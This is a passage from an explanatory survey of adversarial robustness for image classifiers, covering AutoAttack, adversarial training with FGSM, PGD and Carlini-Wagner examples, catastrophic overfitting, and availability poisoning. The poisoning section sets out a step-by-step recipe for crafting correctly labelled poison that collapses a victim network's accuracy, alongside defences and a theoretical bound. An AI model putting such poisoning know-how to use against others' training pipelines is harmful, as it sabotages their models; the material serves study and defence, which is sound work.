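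This result isn't comparable with the ImageNet figures because the test used only MNIST, and a higher κ makes the change to the image larger, with no budget to limit it. Kurakin and colleagues found that larger changes help every method. When they doubled ε from 8 to 16, the number of examples that fooled the source network rose by less than 1%, but the number that also fooled a second network rose by more than 20%. Some of κ's benefit may therefore come from changing the image more.

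### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Researchers who evaluate a defence today seldom rely on any of the three attacks alone. The usual test is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced together with Auto-PGD. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so the designers of a defence can't weaken the test by tuning it badly:

- untargeted Auto-PGD with cross-entropy as the loss
- targeted Auto-PGD with a new loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn
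- FAB, a gradient-based attack that looks for the smallest change, also aimed at nine classes
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's output scores but no gradients

The new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), is a descendant of Carlini and Wagner's logit gap. For an untargeted attack on an image with correct class y, it is

DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

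For a picture of a dog with logits of 2, 1 and 0 for dog, parrot and cat, DLR is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. If a defence multiplies all the logits by 100, DLR is still −0.5, while the plain logit gap grows from 1 to 100. A defence therefore can't disturb the attack just by rescaling its outputs. When Croce and Hein ran Auto-PGD on 43 defended models, mean accuracy under attack was 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with Carlini and Wagner's loss and 48.5% with DLR. On individual models, Carlini and Wagner's loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

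AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds, which matters because each attack fails badly on some models. One defended CIFAR-10 network classified 79.3% of clean images correctly, and FAB could not fool it on any of them. The two versions of Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 40.0% and 32.3%, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%. All four together reduced it to 18.5%, compared with the 52.4% accuracy under attack that the network's designers had reported.

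Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 models from recently published defences. All but one were less accurate under the attack than their designers had reported, 13 of them by more than 10 percentage points. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 44.0% accurate, only 3 points below the reported 47.0%. The one exception was 0.03 points more accurate than its designers had reported using PGD with 180 restarts.

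RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, with separate rankings for L∞ and L2. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) describe evaluations of more than 120 models. They also invite adaptive attacks, each designed for a specific defence, because new defences might otherwise resist only AutoAttack.

An AutoAttack score is still an upper limit on a model's robustness, since a better attack may always exist. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) used a program to assemble the set of attacks, adding at each stage the one that helped most per extra iteration. On 29 of 45 leading RobustBench defences, their sets gave a lower accuracy than any earlier evaluation.

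Another objection is that the test is unrealistic. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that even simple detectors recognise nearly all AutoAttack examples at the standard L∞ budget of 8/255, so a system with a detector would stop most of them. But AutoAttack isn't designed to avoid detection, and an attacker who knew about the detector could try to evade it. The objection is a good reason not to use the leaderboard to predict how models will perform against real attacks, but it doesn't make a model with a low score any more robust.

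### What evaluations report now

*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) calls AutoAttack a standard robustness evaluation and links its adoption to earlier defences that had only hidden their gradients. The older attacks now have more specialised uses. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) runs PGD on validation images after each pass through the training data to decide when to stop training, and uses Auto-PGD and AutoAttack only on the final models. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) runs both the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack.

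*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) follows a 2019 checklist for evaluators, which includes using varied attacks, adapting them to the defence and verifying that they have converged. AutoAttack provides the variety and some checks on convergence, but evaluators still have to use their judgement to design the adaptive attack.

Reporting results on FGSM alone is a weak evaluation. Kurakin and colleagues advised against it in 2016, because FGSM uses the correct label to compute its step, and a model trained on FGSM examples can learn to identify the label from the pattern of the change. Croce and Hein blamed many poor evaluations on papers that used only PGD or weaker versions of it, such as FGSM. Even *Evasion Attacks* (2026), a deliberately simple study meant for students to reproduce, reports both FGSM and PGD to avoid depending on a single attack.

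FGSM is still common where computing power is limited or robustness is only one of many things to check. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) calls it the most widely used attack for evaluation, though Croce and Hein described PGD that way in 2020. The paper uses FGSM as its main gradient-based test and adds a simplified attack that needs no gradients, on the grounds that resistance to FGSM is only part of a model's security. Its hardened models were trained on FGSM examples and resisted FGSM better than undefended models did, which is weak evidence that they would resist BIM or the Carlini-Wagner attack.

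## Training a model on each kind of example

Adversarial training runs an attack on the current model at every training step. The attack could be FGSM, BIM or Carlini-Wagner, which differ in how close they come to the worst allowed change to the input and in how much computation they need.

### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low loss on the training images as they are. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst allowed version of each image:

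minimise over θ the sum, over all training examples (x, y), of max J(θ, x + δ, y), where δ stays within the budget ε

The attacker solves the inner maximisation, while the defender solves the outer minimisation. Mądry and colleagues point out that if the true inner maximum is close to zero, no change within the budget can fool the model. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate it with an attack, and a weak attack makes the model look safer than it is.

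One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and their labels.
2. Attack each image, using the model's current weights and staying within ε.
3. Keep the correct labels, so that an attacked picture of a dog still counts as a dog.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss on the attacked images with respect to the weights, and update the weights.
5. Take the next batch and attack the updated model.

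Step 4 treats the attacked images as fixed, although the attack would have produced different images for different weights. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for a neural network, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

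In the example of the two-pixel classifier with the score 2x₁ − x₂, FGSM with ε = 0.25 turned the picture of a dog (0.5, 0.3) into (0.25, 0.55), which scores −0.05. On this attacked picture, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is (−0.13, −0.28). A training step with a learning rate of 1 therefore moves the weights from (2, −1) to (2.13, −0.72). The attacked picture now scores 0.14, so the model classifies it as a dog. The same step on the unmodified picture would have raised the attacked picture's score only to 0.05.

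Adversarial examples can instead be made once and added to the training data, but this fixed set goes out of date as the model learns. Suppose later steps move the weights to (2, 0.5). The old example (0.25, 0.55) has a brighter second pixel than the original, which now helps the model, and its score is 0.78. A new attack would darken that pixel, producing (0.25, 0.05) with a score of 0.53.

### Training on FGSM examples

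Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images, with the loss

α·J(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)·J(θ, x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

They set α to 0.5, which weights the two parts equally, and did not try other values. With ε = 0.25, a maxout network's error rate on FGSM examples from MNIST fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network was still overconfident, with a mean confidence of 81.4% on the FGSM examples it got wrong.

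Training with random noise did not have this effect. A network trained with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel had an error rate of 86.2% on FGSM examples, and one trained with uniform noise between -0.25 and 0.25 had a rate of 90.4%. Random changes mostly cancel out, so they rarely give the network a hard example to learn from.

Training on FGSM examples also reduced the error rate on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network reached an average of 0.78%. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the improvement to regularisation, meaning that the FGSM examples kept the network from fitting its training set too closely.

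Kurakin and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet. They replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch with attacked versions and gave each a weight of 0.3, so the attacked images carried 23% of the total weight. They drew a new ε for each image, between 0 and 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, because a network trained at one value became robust only at that value. Training on examples from Step-LL, the one-step attack aimed at the least likely class, raised accuracy on such examples at ε = 16 from 29.5% to 73.9%. Against BIM, however, the trained network was less accurate than an ordinary one (23.2% versus 25.9%). Goodfellow and colleagues' figure of 17.9% also applies only to the attack used in training.

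### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained the same network on FGSM examples instead, it correctly classified 76.6% of clean images and between 86.2% and 88.7% of FGSM examples, depending on ε. The attack made images easier to classify because FGSM's single step is so predictable that the network could recognise the correct label from it. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking, and count a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an attacked image made with the correct label but misclassifies the corresponding image made without it.

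The remedy for label leaking is an attack that doesn't use the correct label. A network trained and tested on Step-LL examples was 77.3% accurate on clean images and 72.0% to 73.4% on attacked ones. Aiming at a random class worked about as well. Training on examples made with the network's own prediction in place of the correct label helped much less. Accuracy on FGSM examples stayed between 40% and 43%, only a few points above an ordinary network's. Leaking also disappeared with iterative attacks, probably because their changes are more varied.

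Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST network also leaks labels, but on only 79 of 10,000 examples at ε = 0.3, too few to explain its improvement.

### Catastrophic overfitting

A network trained on FGSM examples can also lose its resistance to stronger attacks abruptly. It becomes fairly robust to PGD at first, and then, within an epoch or two (an epoch is one pass through the training data), its accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero. Its accuracy on FGSM examples stays high. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named this catastrophic overfitting and suggested that it had caused earlier attempts at FGSM training to fail. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and tested them with 50 steps of PGD and 10 random restarts:

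| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from the original image, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

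Wong and colleagues blamed the collapse on a lack of variety in the training examples. FGSM from the original image moves nearly every pixel by exactly the limit, ε, so the network learns to resist changes of that size and may fail on smaller ones. When they attacked a collapsed network with PGD, more of the pixel changes fell between zero and the limit. A random start produces these intermediate changes. The failure of the 16/255 step fits this explanation, because a pixel that starts within 8/255 of its original value and moves by 16/255 always ends up at the limit after clipping.

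The choice of random start affects how well the training works. Tramèr and colleagues had earlier moved each example randomly by half the budget, then taken a step with the other half. When Wong and colleagues trained MNIST networks this way with ten different random seeds, accuracy under PGD averaged 34.6% with a standard deviation of 36.1 points, so some runs worked and others collapsed. Starting at a random point anywhere in the allowed region and taking a full step raised the average to 86.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

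Even with random starts, FGSM training can fail at larger budgets. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a CIFAR-10 network this way with a budget of 16/255. It collapsed in the thirteenth epoch and ended with 80.80% accuracy on clean images, 76.62% on FGSM examples and 0.00% under 10-step PGD. They argue that the changes FGSM makes to a collapsed network's inputs contain a pattern specific to each class, which the network uses as a shortcut to the label, much as a backdoored network uses a trigger. Penalising changes that resembled their class average prevented the collapse and left 33.99% accuracy under the same PGD attack. On their account, catastrophic overfitting resembles label leaking, because in both cases the attack helps the network identify the label.

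Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network's weights every 100 batches while its robustness collapsed. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The FGSM and PGD directions, which had a cosine similarity of 0.82, became perpendicular. Pan also averaged the weights over recent training steps and followed the straight line from this average to the collapsed weights. Along that line, 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared, but the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%. Minimising this loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back toward the average.

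### Fixes and their price

The simplest protection is to test the network with PGD during training and keep the weights from before the collapse. Wong and colleagues tested with five PGD steps on one batch per epoch. The test must be strong enough to detect the collapse, because after the one that Pan recorded, accuracy under a three-step attack with steps of 2/255 rose to 86%.

Other fixes change the attack or the loss:

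- Start the attack from changes saved from earlier epochs, or from noise that extends beyond the budget.
- Penalise the network when its input gradient changes direction between neighbouring points, which keeps a single step accurate.
- Penalise differences between its outputs for a clean image and for the attacked copy.
- Penalise attacked images whose loss is lower than before the attack. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a few of these appear before the collapse, so they can serve as an early warning.

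Pan's own fix is to reset the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best. He added it to a method that penalises output differences. That method had collapsed in half of its runs, but with the reset, none of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, and mean accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%. This is limited evidence, since there were only four runs and only one needed the reset. When the threshold in that run was 10 points instead of 8, the reset came one epoch later and accuracy ended at 7.94%. The reset can't fix plain FGSM training, where the averaged weights also drift.

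Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty fast methods using the same networks, training schedule and data. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 min |
| FGSM from a random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 min |
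| LIET, which removes label information | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 min |
| NuAT, which penalises output differences | 81.0% | 50.1% | 49 min |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 min |

Plain FGSM does not score zero here because Pan and Yao kept the weights from each run that performed best on held-out images. The best one-step methods came within half a point of PGD's robustness in about 40% of the time. Pan and Yao also say that one-step methods can surpass PGD, and they do so by a wide margin when they use weight averaging and PGD does not (PGD then scores 44.3%).

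The faster methods can be less accurate on clean images. On the harder CIFAR-100 dataset, which has 100 classes, LIET was only 0.3 points less robust than PGD but classified 50.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 57.6% for PGD. NuAT was one of the best methods on CIFAR-10, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was only 14.4% on CIFAR-100, so a fast method that works well on one dataset may not work well on another.

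### Training on BIM and PGD examples

An iterative attack finds a higher loss than FGSM within the same perturbation limit, so it better approximates the inner maximum in adversarial training. Kurakin and colleagues tried training on iterative examples on ImageNet, but their models became no more robust and lost accuracy on clean images. They suspected that the networks were too small.

Mądry and colleagues succeeded on CIFAR-10 with a network ten times wider than a standard one. They replaced every training image with a PGD example, using a budget of 8/255, a random start and 7 steps of size 2/255. They saw no need for several restarts because each image gets a new random start each epoch. The network was 56.1% accurate on FGSM examples, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Unlike the networks trained on one-step examples, it kept most of its resistance against a stronger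 attack than the one used in training.

Their experiments also supported the suspicion that network size matters. Some small MNIST networks that could learn to classify ordinary digits predicted the same class for every image when trained against PGD. Separating whole regions around the images requires a more complicated boundary than separating only the images themselves.

Each attack step adds computation to training. Ordinary training computes one gradient per batch, for the weights. An attack with N steps adds N more, so FGSM training needs two and 7-step PGD training needs eight. On Wong and colleagues' hardware, an epoch took 25 seconds with FGSM and 105 seconds with PGD, which is close to that fourfold difference. PGD needed fewer epochs to reach 45% accuracy under attack, so the gap in total time was smaller, at 6.3 minutes for FGSM and 17.5 minutes for PGD.

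Most of the speedup had little to do with the attack. Mądry and colleagues' original code would have taken about 83 hours on the same machine. Wong and colleagues cut PGD training to 17.5 minutes by using a smaller network, lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, which greatly reduces the number of epochs needed. "Free" adversarial training obtains the gradients for the pixels and the weights in a single computation, and repeats each batch several times to strengthen the attack. It took 17.4 minutes, about the same as PGD, because it needed 80 epochs instead of 10.

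### Why the full Carlini-Wagner search is rarely used

The Carlini-Wagner attack's most thorough setting requires 200,000 gradients for each image, compared with 7 for the PGD attack above. Wong and colleagues' timings imply that computing one gradient for every image in the CIFAR-10 training set takes about 13 seconds. At that speed, one epoch with the full search would take about 30 days. Even with a single value of the constant c and 1,000 steps, an epoch would take over three and a half hours. The defender would have to repeat the search in every epoch because the weights keep changing.

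The training objective also requires the change that gives the highest loss within the budget, not the smallest change that fools the model. Suppose the budget is 0.03. If the nearest adversarial example to an image is at a distance of 0.02, the search with κ = 0 stops at the class boundary and leaves a third of the budget unused. If the nearest one is at 0.05, the search returns a change that exceeds the budget.

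Training takes less computation if the defender keeps the Carlini-Wagner attack's margin loss but drops its search. The defender runs PGD as usual but follows the gradient of the logit gap instead of the cross-entropy, which takes no more computation per step. Mądry and colleagues used this combination to test their networks, though not to train them. Their CIFAR-10 network was 46.8% accurate against 30 steps of PGD with the margin loss and 45.8% accurate against 20 steps with cross-entropy. For a network like this one, training on the margin loss would probably add little. The margin loss is more useful where large logits make the gradient of the cross-entropy vanish.

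A defender who wants examples near the boundary can use a minimum-change attack that needs less computation, such as DeepFool, which does not have to search for c. Another approach takes ordinary gradient steps but shrinks the allowed distance a little whenever the image fools the model and enlarges it whenever it doesn't. With 100 steps, this would need about 100 gradients per image, which is more than ten times as many as 7-step PGD needs but a two-thousandth of the number needed for the full search. The defender can then scale back any change that exceeds the budget.

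### The cost in clean accuracy

Training a network to resist strong attacks usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was 95.2% accurate with ordinary training and 87.3% accurate with PGD training. Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet network lost only 0.8 percentage points, but it resisted only one-step attacks.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, estimated this loss for all 186 adversarially trained models in four RobustBench rankings. He compared each model with an ordinarily trained one of the same architecture or, where no figure existed, a similar one:

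| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean loss, same or similar architecture | Mean loss, same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |

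The comparison is rough, because the ordinary models' figures come from other people's training runs. About a quarter of the models in the larger CIFAR-10 group also trained on extra data, which probably makes their loss of clean accuracy look smaller. Mean clean accuracy in that group rose from 87.1% for models published in 2018 to 91.4% for those published in 2024, the latest year covered, so the loss has shrunk but not disappeared.

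*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) summarises two explanations. Tsipras and colleagues proved that accuracy and robustness conflict for some distributions of data, and Ilyas and colleagues traced the conflict to non-robust features. Suppose a non-robust feature indicates the right class 95% of the time but an attacker can reverse it within the perturbation budget, while a robust feature is right 85% of the time and the attacker can't affect it. A model that relies on the non-robust feature is 95% accurate on clean images but can be wrong on every attacked one, whereas a model that relies on the robust feature is 85% accurate on both.

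A larger perturbation budget in training lets the attacker alter more features. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) compares two versions of a training method, ReBAT, on CIFAR-10. Raising the budget to 10/255 partway through training reduced clean accuracy from 82.09% to 77.57%, while accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 50.72% to 50.91%.

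## Availability poisoning: small changes spread through the training set

Adversarial training has worked best against delusive attacks, the kind of availability poisoning that leaves every label correct. The poisoner changes an image by at most a small amount, usually 8/255 in L∞ norm, and most of these attacks alter every image in the training set. The poisoner may be a saboteur, but much of the research aims to protect people's data. Someone who publishes photographs could alter them first so that anyone who collects them without permission can't train a useful model on them.

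### Adversarial examples as poison

The poison can consist of ordinary adversarial examples. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, made theirs as follows:

1. Train a "crafting" network on clean data and freeze its weights.
2. Attack every training image with 250 steps of PGD, within a budget of 8/255.
3. Release the attacked images with their original, correct labels.

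The victim then trains a new network from scratch, and the poisoner doesn't need to know its architecture or training settings. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images fell from 94.56% to 6.25%, below the 10% expected from random guessing. Random noise of the same size reduced it only to 90.52%.

An attack that is strong at test time need not make strong poison, so Fowl and colleagues compared several attacks directly. These are the victims' accuracies on clean CIFAR-10 test images:

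| Poison made with | VGG19 | ResNet-18 | GoogLeNet | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 92.24% | 94.56% | 94.68% | 94.90% | 92.31% |
| FGSM | 65.32% | 76.35% | 47.50% | 59.44% | 74.77% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 59.82% | 48.40% | 19.25% | 43.40% | 45.62% |
| PGD, 250 steps | 10.98% | 6.25% | 7.03% | 7.16% | 6.11% |

PGD made by far the strongest poison, and more steps made it stronger. The ResNet-18 reached 16.53% accuracy with 50 steps and 9.87% with 100. The Carlini-Wagner row probably doesn't come from the full search for the smallest change, because another table in the same appendix lists identical figures under "CW loss", among poisons made with PGD. This poison may be weak because the Carlini-Wagner loss stops changing once the wrong class leads by the chosen margin, whereas cross-entropy keeps pushing the image further into that class. The full search would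 probably make even weaker poison.

The 6.25% figure comes from one of the stronger sets of untargeted poison that Fowl and colleagues generated. They found that the strength of untargeted poison varied with the random starting point. A class-targeted version, which pushes all images of one class towards the same wrong class, was more stable and left the ResNet-18 with 7.25% accuracy.

On ImageNet, the choice of target mattered much more. Untargeted poison reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63%, and class-targeted poison reduced it to 1.45%. Even with a budget of 4/255, class-targeted poison reduced accuracy to 3.57%. Fowl and colleagues suspect that untargeted attacks push ImageNet pictures into a small number of the 1,000 classes. The added patterns would then carry little information about the label, and the victim model would not learn to rely on them.

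Earlier in 2021, Huang, Ma and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion in *Unlearnable Examples*. They altered each CIFAR-10 image with 20 steps of PGD and found that networks still learned from the altered images. The smaller number of steps and the instability of untargeted poison may explain the disagreement, but neither group isolated the cause.

### Useful features that small changes can reverse

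Why would correctly labelled pictures teach a network the wrong thing? Fowl and colleagues drew their explanation from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, who define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1:

- A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, so that f tends to have the same sign as the correct label.
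- A useful feature is robust if this average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image.
- A useful feature is non-robust if the attacker can push the average below zero.

Ordinary training uses both robust and non-robust features, because both lower the loss. To test whether non-robust features are enough to classify real images, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labelled the image with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled throughout, with dogs marked as cats. Yet when the wrong classes were chosen at random, a network trained on this set classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data.

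When every image of a class received the same wrong label, accuracy was 43.7%. This version is stronger evidence because a network that learned what dogs look like from images labeled "cat" would call real dogs cats. The correct answers must therefore have come from the small changes.

Fowl and colleagues used the same kind of image with the opposite label. Their altered dog image carries features of a cat but keeps the label "dog", so the victim model learns to associate cat features with "dog". It then classifies unaltered cats as dogs, which is how its accuracy can fall below chance. With class-targeted poison, victim models confused the same classes that the poisoner had paired.

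Relabelling reversed most of the damage. When Fowl and colleagues gave each poisoned image the class that the crafting network predicted for it, the ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 6.25% to 78.98%. Using the crafting network's full list of probabilities as the label gave 75.69%. As a control, they applied the crafting network's labels to photographs of house numbers. A ResNet-18 trained on those reached only 30.19% on CIFAR-10, so the labels alone don't explain the recovery. They also removed every picture of a cat from the relabelled data. The victim network still recognised cats at test time, although its only training examples for that class were pictures of another class altered towards "cat".

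A victim can't use relabelling as a defence, because relabelling requires the crafting network, and training such a network requires clean data that the victim lacks.

The choice of network used to craft the poison also fits this explanation. When Fowl and colleagues crafted it on an adversarially trained network, the victim kept 81.79% accuracy. An adversarially trained network relies mostly on robust features, and a change of 8/255 can't turn those into the features of another class.

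*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls adversarial examples that don't exploit non-robust features "adversarial bugs". They depend on blind spots in one particular set of weights, so they should make poor poison, since a new network with different weights would have nothing to learn from them. Ilyas and colleagues cite an experiment by Nakkiran that is consistent with this, in which adversarial changes designed not to transfer between networks were no use for training a good classifier.

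### Why fixed examples harm and renewed ones help

Adversarial training repairs the damage done by Fowl and colleagues' poison, even though both use attacked images with correct labels. Adversarial training attacks the network being trained, while the poisoner attacks a separate crafting network once, and the images never change again. The rule "cat features mean dog" therefore lowers the victim's loss in every epoch, and nothing in training contradicts it.

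Fowl and colleagues' victim networks learned such rules almost perfectly. The ResNet-18 classified 99.99% of the poisoned training images correctly but only 6.16% of their clean originals. Most of the clean originals are adversarial examples for this network, because it misclassifies them even though each lies within 8/255 of a poisoned image that it classifies correctly.

Adversarial training looks for such pictures. Suppose the victim has begun to treat cat features as evidence for "dog". At the next step, the defender's attack searches for the change that most raises the loss on a poisoned dog, and removing the cat features is such a change. The poisoner added them within a budget of 8/255, so an attack with the same budget can remove them. The victim then has to classify the picture as a dog using something the attack can't remove, such as the dog's shape.

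With PGD adversarial training, a ResNet-18 trained on class-targeted poison reached 83.01% accuracy. The best of the other defences that Fowl and colleagues tried, clipping the training gradients and adding noise to them, reached 24.61%. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, reached 15.86%. Adding random noise to the images reached 6.55%, presumably because a random change rarely removes the planted features.

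### Unlearnable examples

Huang and colleagues had introduced a different poison, which lowers the loss instead of raising it. They reasoned that a network learns little from an image whose loss is already close to zero, so a data owner could add "error-minimising" noise to a photograph to keep a network from learning much from it. They called the altered images unlearnable examples.

The noise has to work throughout training, so Huang and colleagues built it alongside a source network. They trained the network for a few steps on the noisy images, updated the noise on every image, and repeated the two stages until the network's training error fell below 1%. Each noise update used 20 steps of targeted BIM, with the correct class as the target.

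With changes of at most 8/255 per pixel, the noise cut a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.77% to 19.93%. A variant that adds the same pattern to every image in a class cut it to 16.42%.

The poison can also protect a single class or person. When Huang and colleagues altered only the pictures of birds, the network misclassified most clean birds but handled the other nine classes normally. In a face-recognition test with more than 10,000 people, the model recognised 16% of clean photographs of the 50 people whose training images carried the noise, and 86% of photographs of everyone else. Fowl and colleagues' adversarial poison reduced recognition of the protected people to 8% in the same setting.

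Adversarial training undid most of the protection. Huang and colleagues reported about 85% accuracy on fully unlearnable CIFAR-10, roughly what adversarial training achieves on clean CIFAR-10. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) explains that the noise makes the loss small at the poisoned image, but adversarial examples made from that image still raise the loss considerably, so the network can learn from them.

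Researchers disagree about how these poisons mislead an ordinary network. A common explanation is that the noise provides a shortcut, a pattern so simple that even a linear classifier can predict the label from it. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* that shortcuts can't fully explain the effect. Linear classifiers trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 still score over 30% on clean images, while deep networks can fall to about 10%. A linear classifier also separates Fowl and colleagues' poison hardly any better than clean data.

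Zhu and colleagues propose that successful poison reduces mutual information, which here measures how much a network's internal features for a poisoned image reveal about its features for the clean original. Across the poisons they compared, larger reductions tended to go with larger losses of accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.78). This correlation doesn't rule out non-robust features as the underlying cause. In their tests, Fowl and colleagues' poison reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 11.21% but left a two-layer network at 55.78%, against 56.15% on clean data. This difference would be expected if the shallow network can't detect the planted features.

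### A bound on the damage

Tao and colleagues proved a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the poison works. Call a model's average loss on unmodified images its ordinary risk, and its average loss on the worst allowed version of each image its adversarial risk. Their theorem is that

ordinary risk on the clean data ≤ adversarial risk on the poisoned data

Adversarial training lowers the right-hand side, which the defender can estimate without the clean data. For the proof on a finite training set, let x be an original image, y its label and x̂ its poisoned copy.

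1. The poisoner moved the image by at most ε, so the distance from x to x̂ is at most ε.
2. Distance is the same in both directions, so x is one of the images within ε of x̂.
3. The highest loss that label y can have within ε of x̂ is therefore at least the loss at x.
4. This holds for every training example, so it also holds for the averages.

Suppose a poisoner moves each pixel of a dog picture by 0.05, from (0.5, 0.3) to (0.45, 0.35). For the two-pixel classifier with the score 2x₁ − x₂, the highest loss for any picture within 0.05 of this copy is 0.51, at (0.40, 0.40). The original picture is also within 0.05 of the copy, so its loss can be at most 0.51, and it is in fact 0.40.

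Tao and colleagues state the theorem for data distributions. They require the poisoned distribution to be within ∞-Wasserstein distance ε of the clean one, which means that one can pair clean and poisoned examples so that no pair differs by more than ε. They treat examples with different labels as infinitely far apart, which excludes label flipping.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- **The norm.** The poisoner's changes must be small in the norm that the defender uses for training.
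- **The labels.** Every label must be correct.
- **The budget.** The defender's ε must be at least as large as the poisoner's.
- **The maximum.** The adversarial risk in the theorem is the true worst case, which PGD only estimates.
- **New images.** A low risk on the training images has to carry over to images that the model has never seen, as in any machine learning.
- **Shuffled data.** The theorem treats the training set as random draws from a distribution. It doesn't cover a poisoner who exploits the order of a sequence.

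The theorem assumes nothing about the share of poisoned images, the method that produced them or the type of classifier, and it holds even if the poisoner knows about the defence. To defeat adversarial training, a poisoner must therefore break one of the theorem's assumptions or keep the adversarial risk high. Later poisons have had some success. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports one that limited PGD training to 74.5% accuracy.

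The bound is also loose. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network misclassified 12.7% of clean images but 54.2% under 20-step PGD, so the bound on such a network's error rate could be no lower than 54.2%. The theorem is a reason to expect adversarial training to help, but we can't use it to predict how much accuracy will return.

### One strong feature and 30,000 weak ones

Tao and colleagues also analysed a simple model in which every accuracy has an exact formula. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has one strong feature with mean y and d weak features with mean ηy, all normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Let σ = 1, η = 0.01 and d = 30,000.

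The strong feature alone has the correct sign 84.1% of the time. A single weak feature has the correct sign 50.4% of the time, but the sum of all 30,000 has it 95.8% of the time. The best classifier for clean data uses both, weighting each feature by its mean:

score = x₁ + 0.01·(sum of the weak features)

When y is 1, this score has a mean of 1 + dη² = 4 and a standard deviation of √(1 + dη²) = 2. The mean is two standard deviations above zero, so the classifier is right 97.7% of the time.

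A poisoner with ε = 0.02 can shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.01y to −0.01y. The best classifier for the poisoned data subtracts the weak features instead of adding them. On clean data with y = 1, its score has a mean of 1 − 3 = −2 and a standard deviation of 2, so it is right only 15.9% of the time.

Suppose the victim uses adversarial training with the same ε. If the classifier gives a weak feature a negative weight, which fits the poisoned data, the attack used in training can shift that feature's mean from −0.01y back to 0.01y, and the feature then counts against the correct label. If the weight is positive, the attack can shift the mean to −0.03y, and the feature counts against the correct label even more. The best weight is therefore zero. When y is 1, the attack can reduce the strong feature's mean only from 1 to 0.98, so the robust classifier relies on that feature alone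 and is right 84.1% of the time on clean data.

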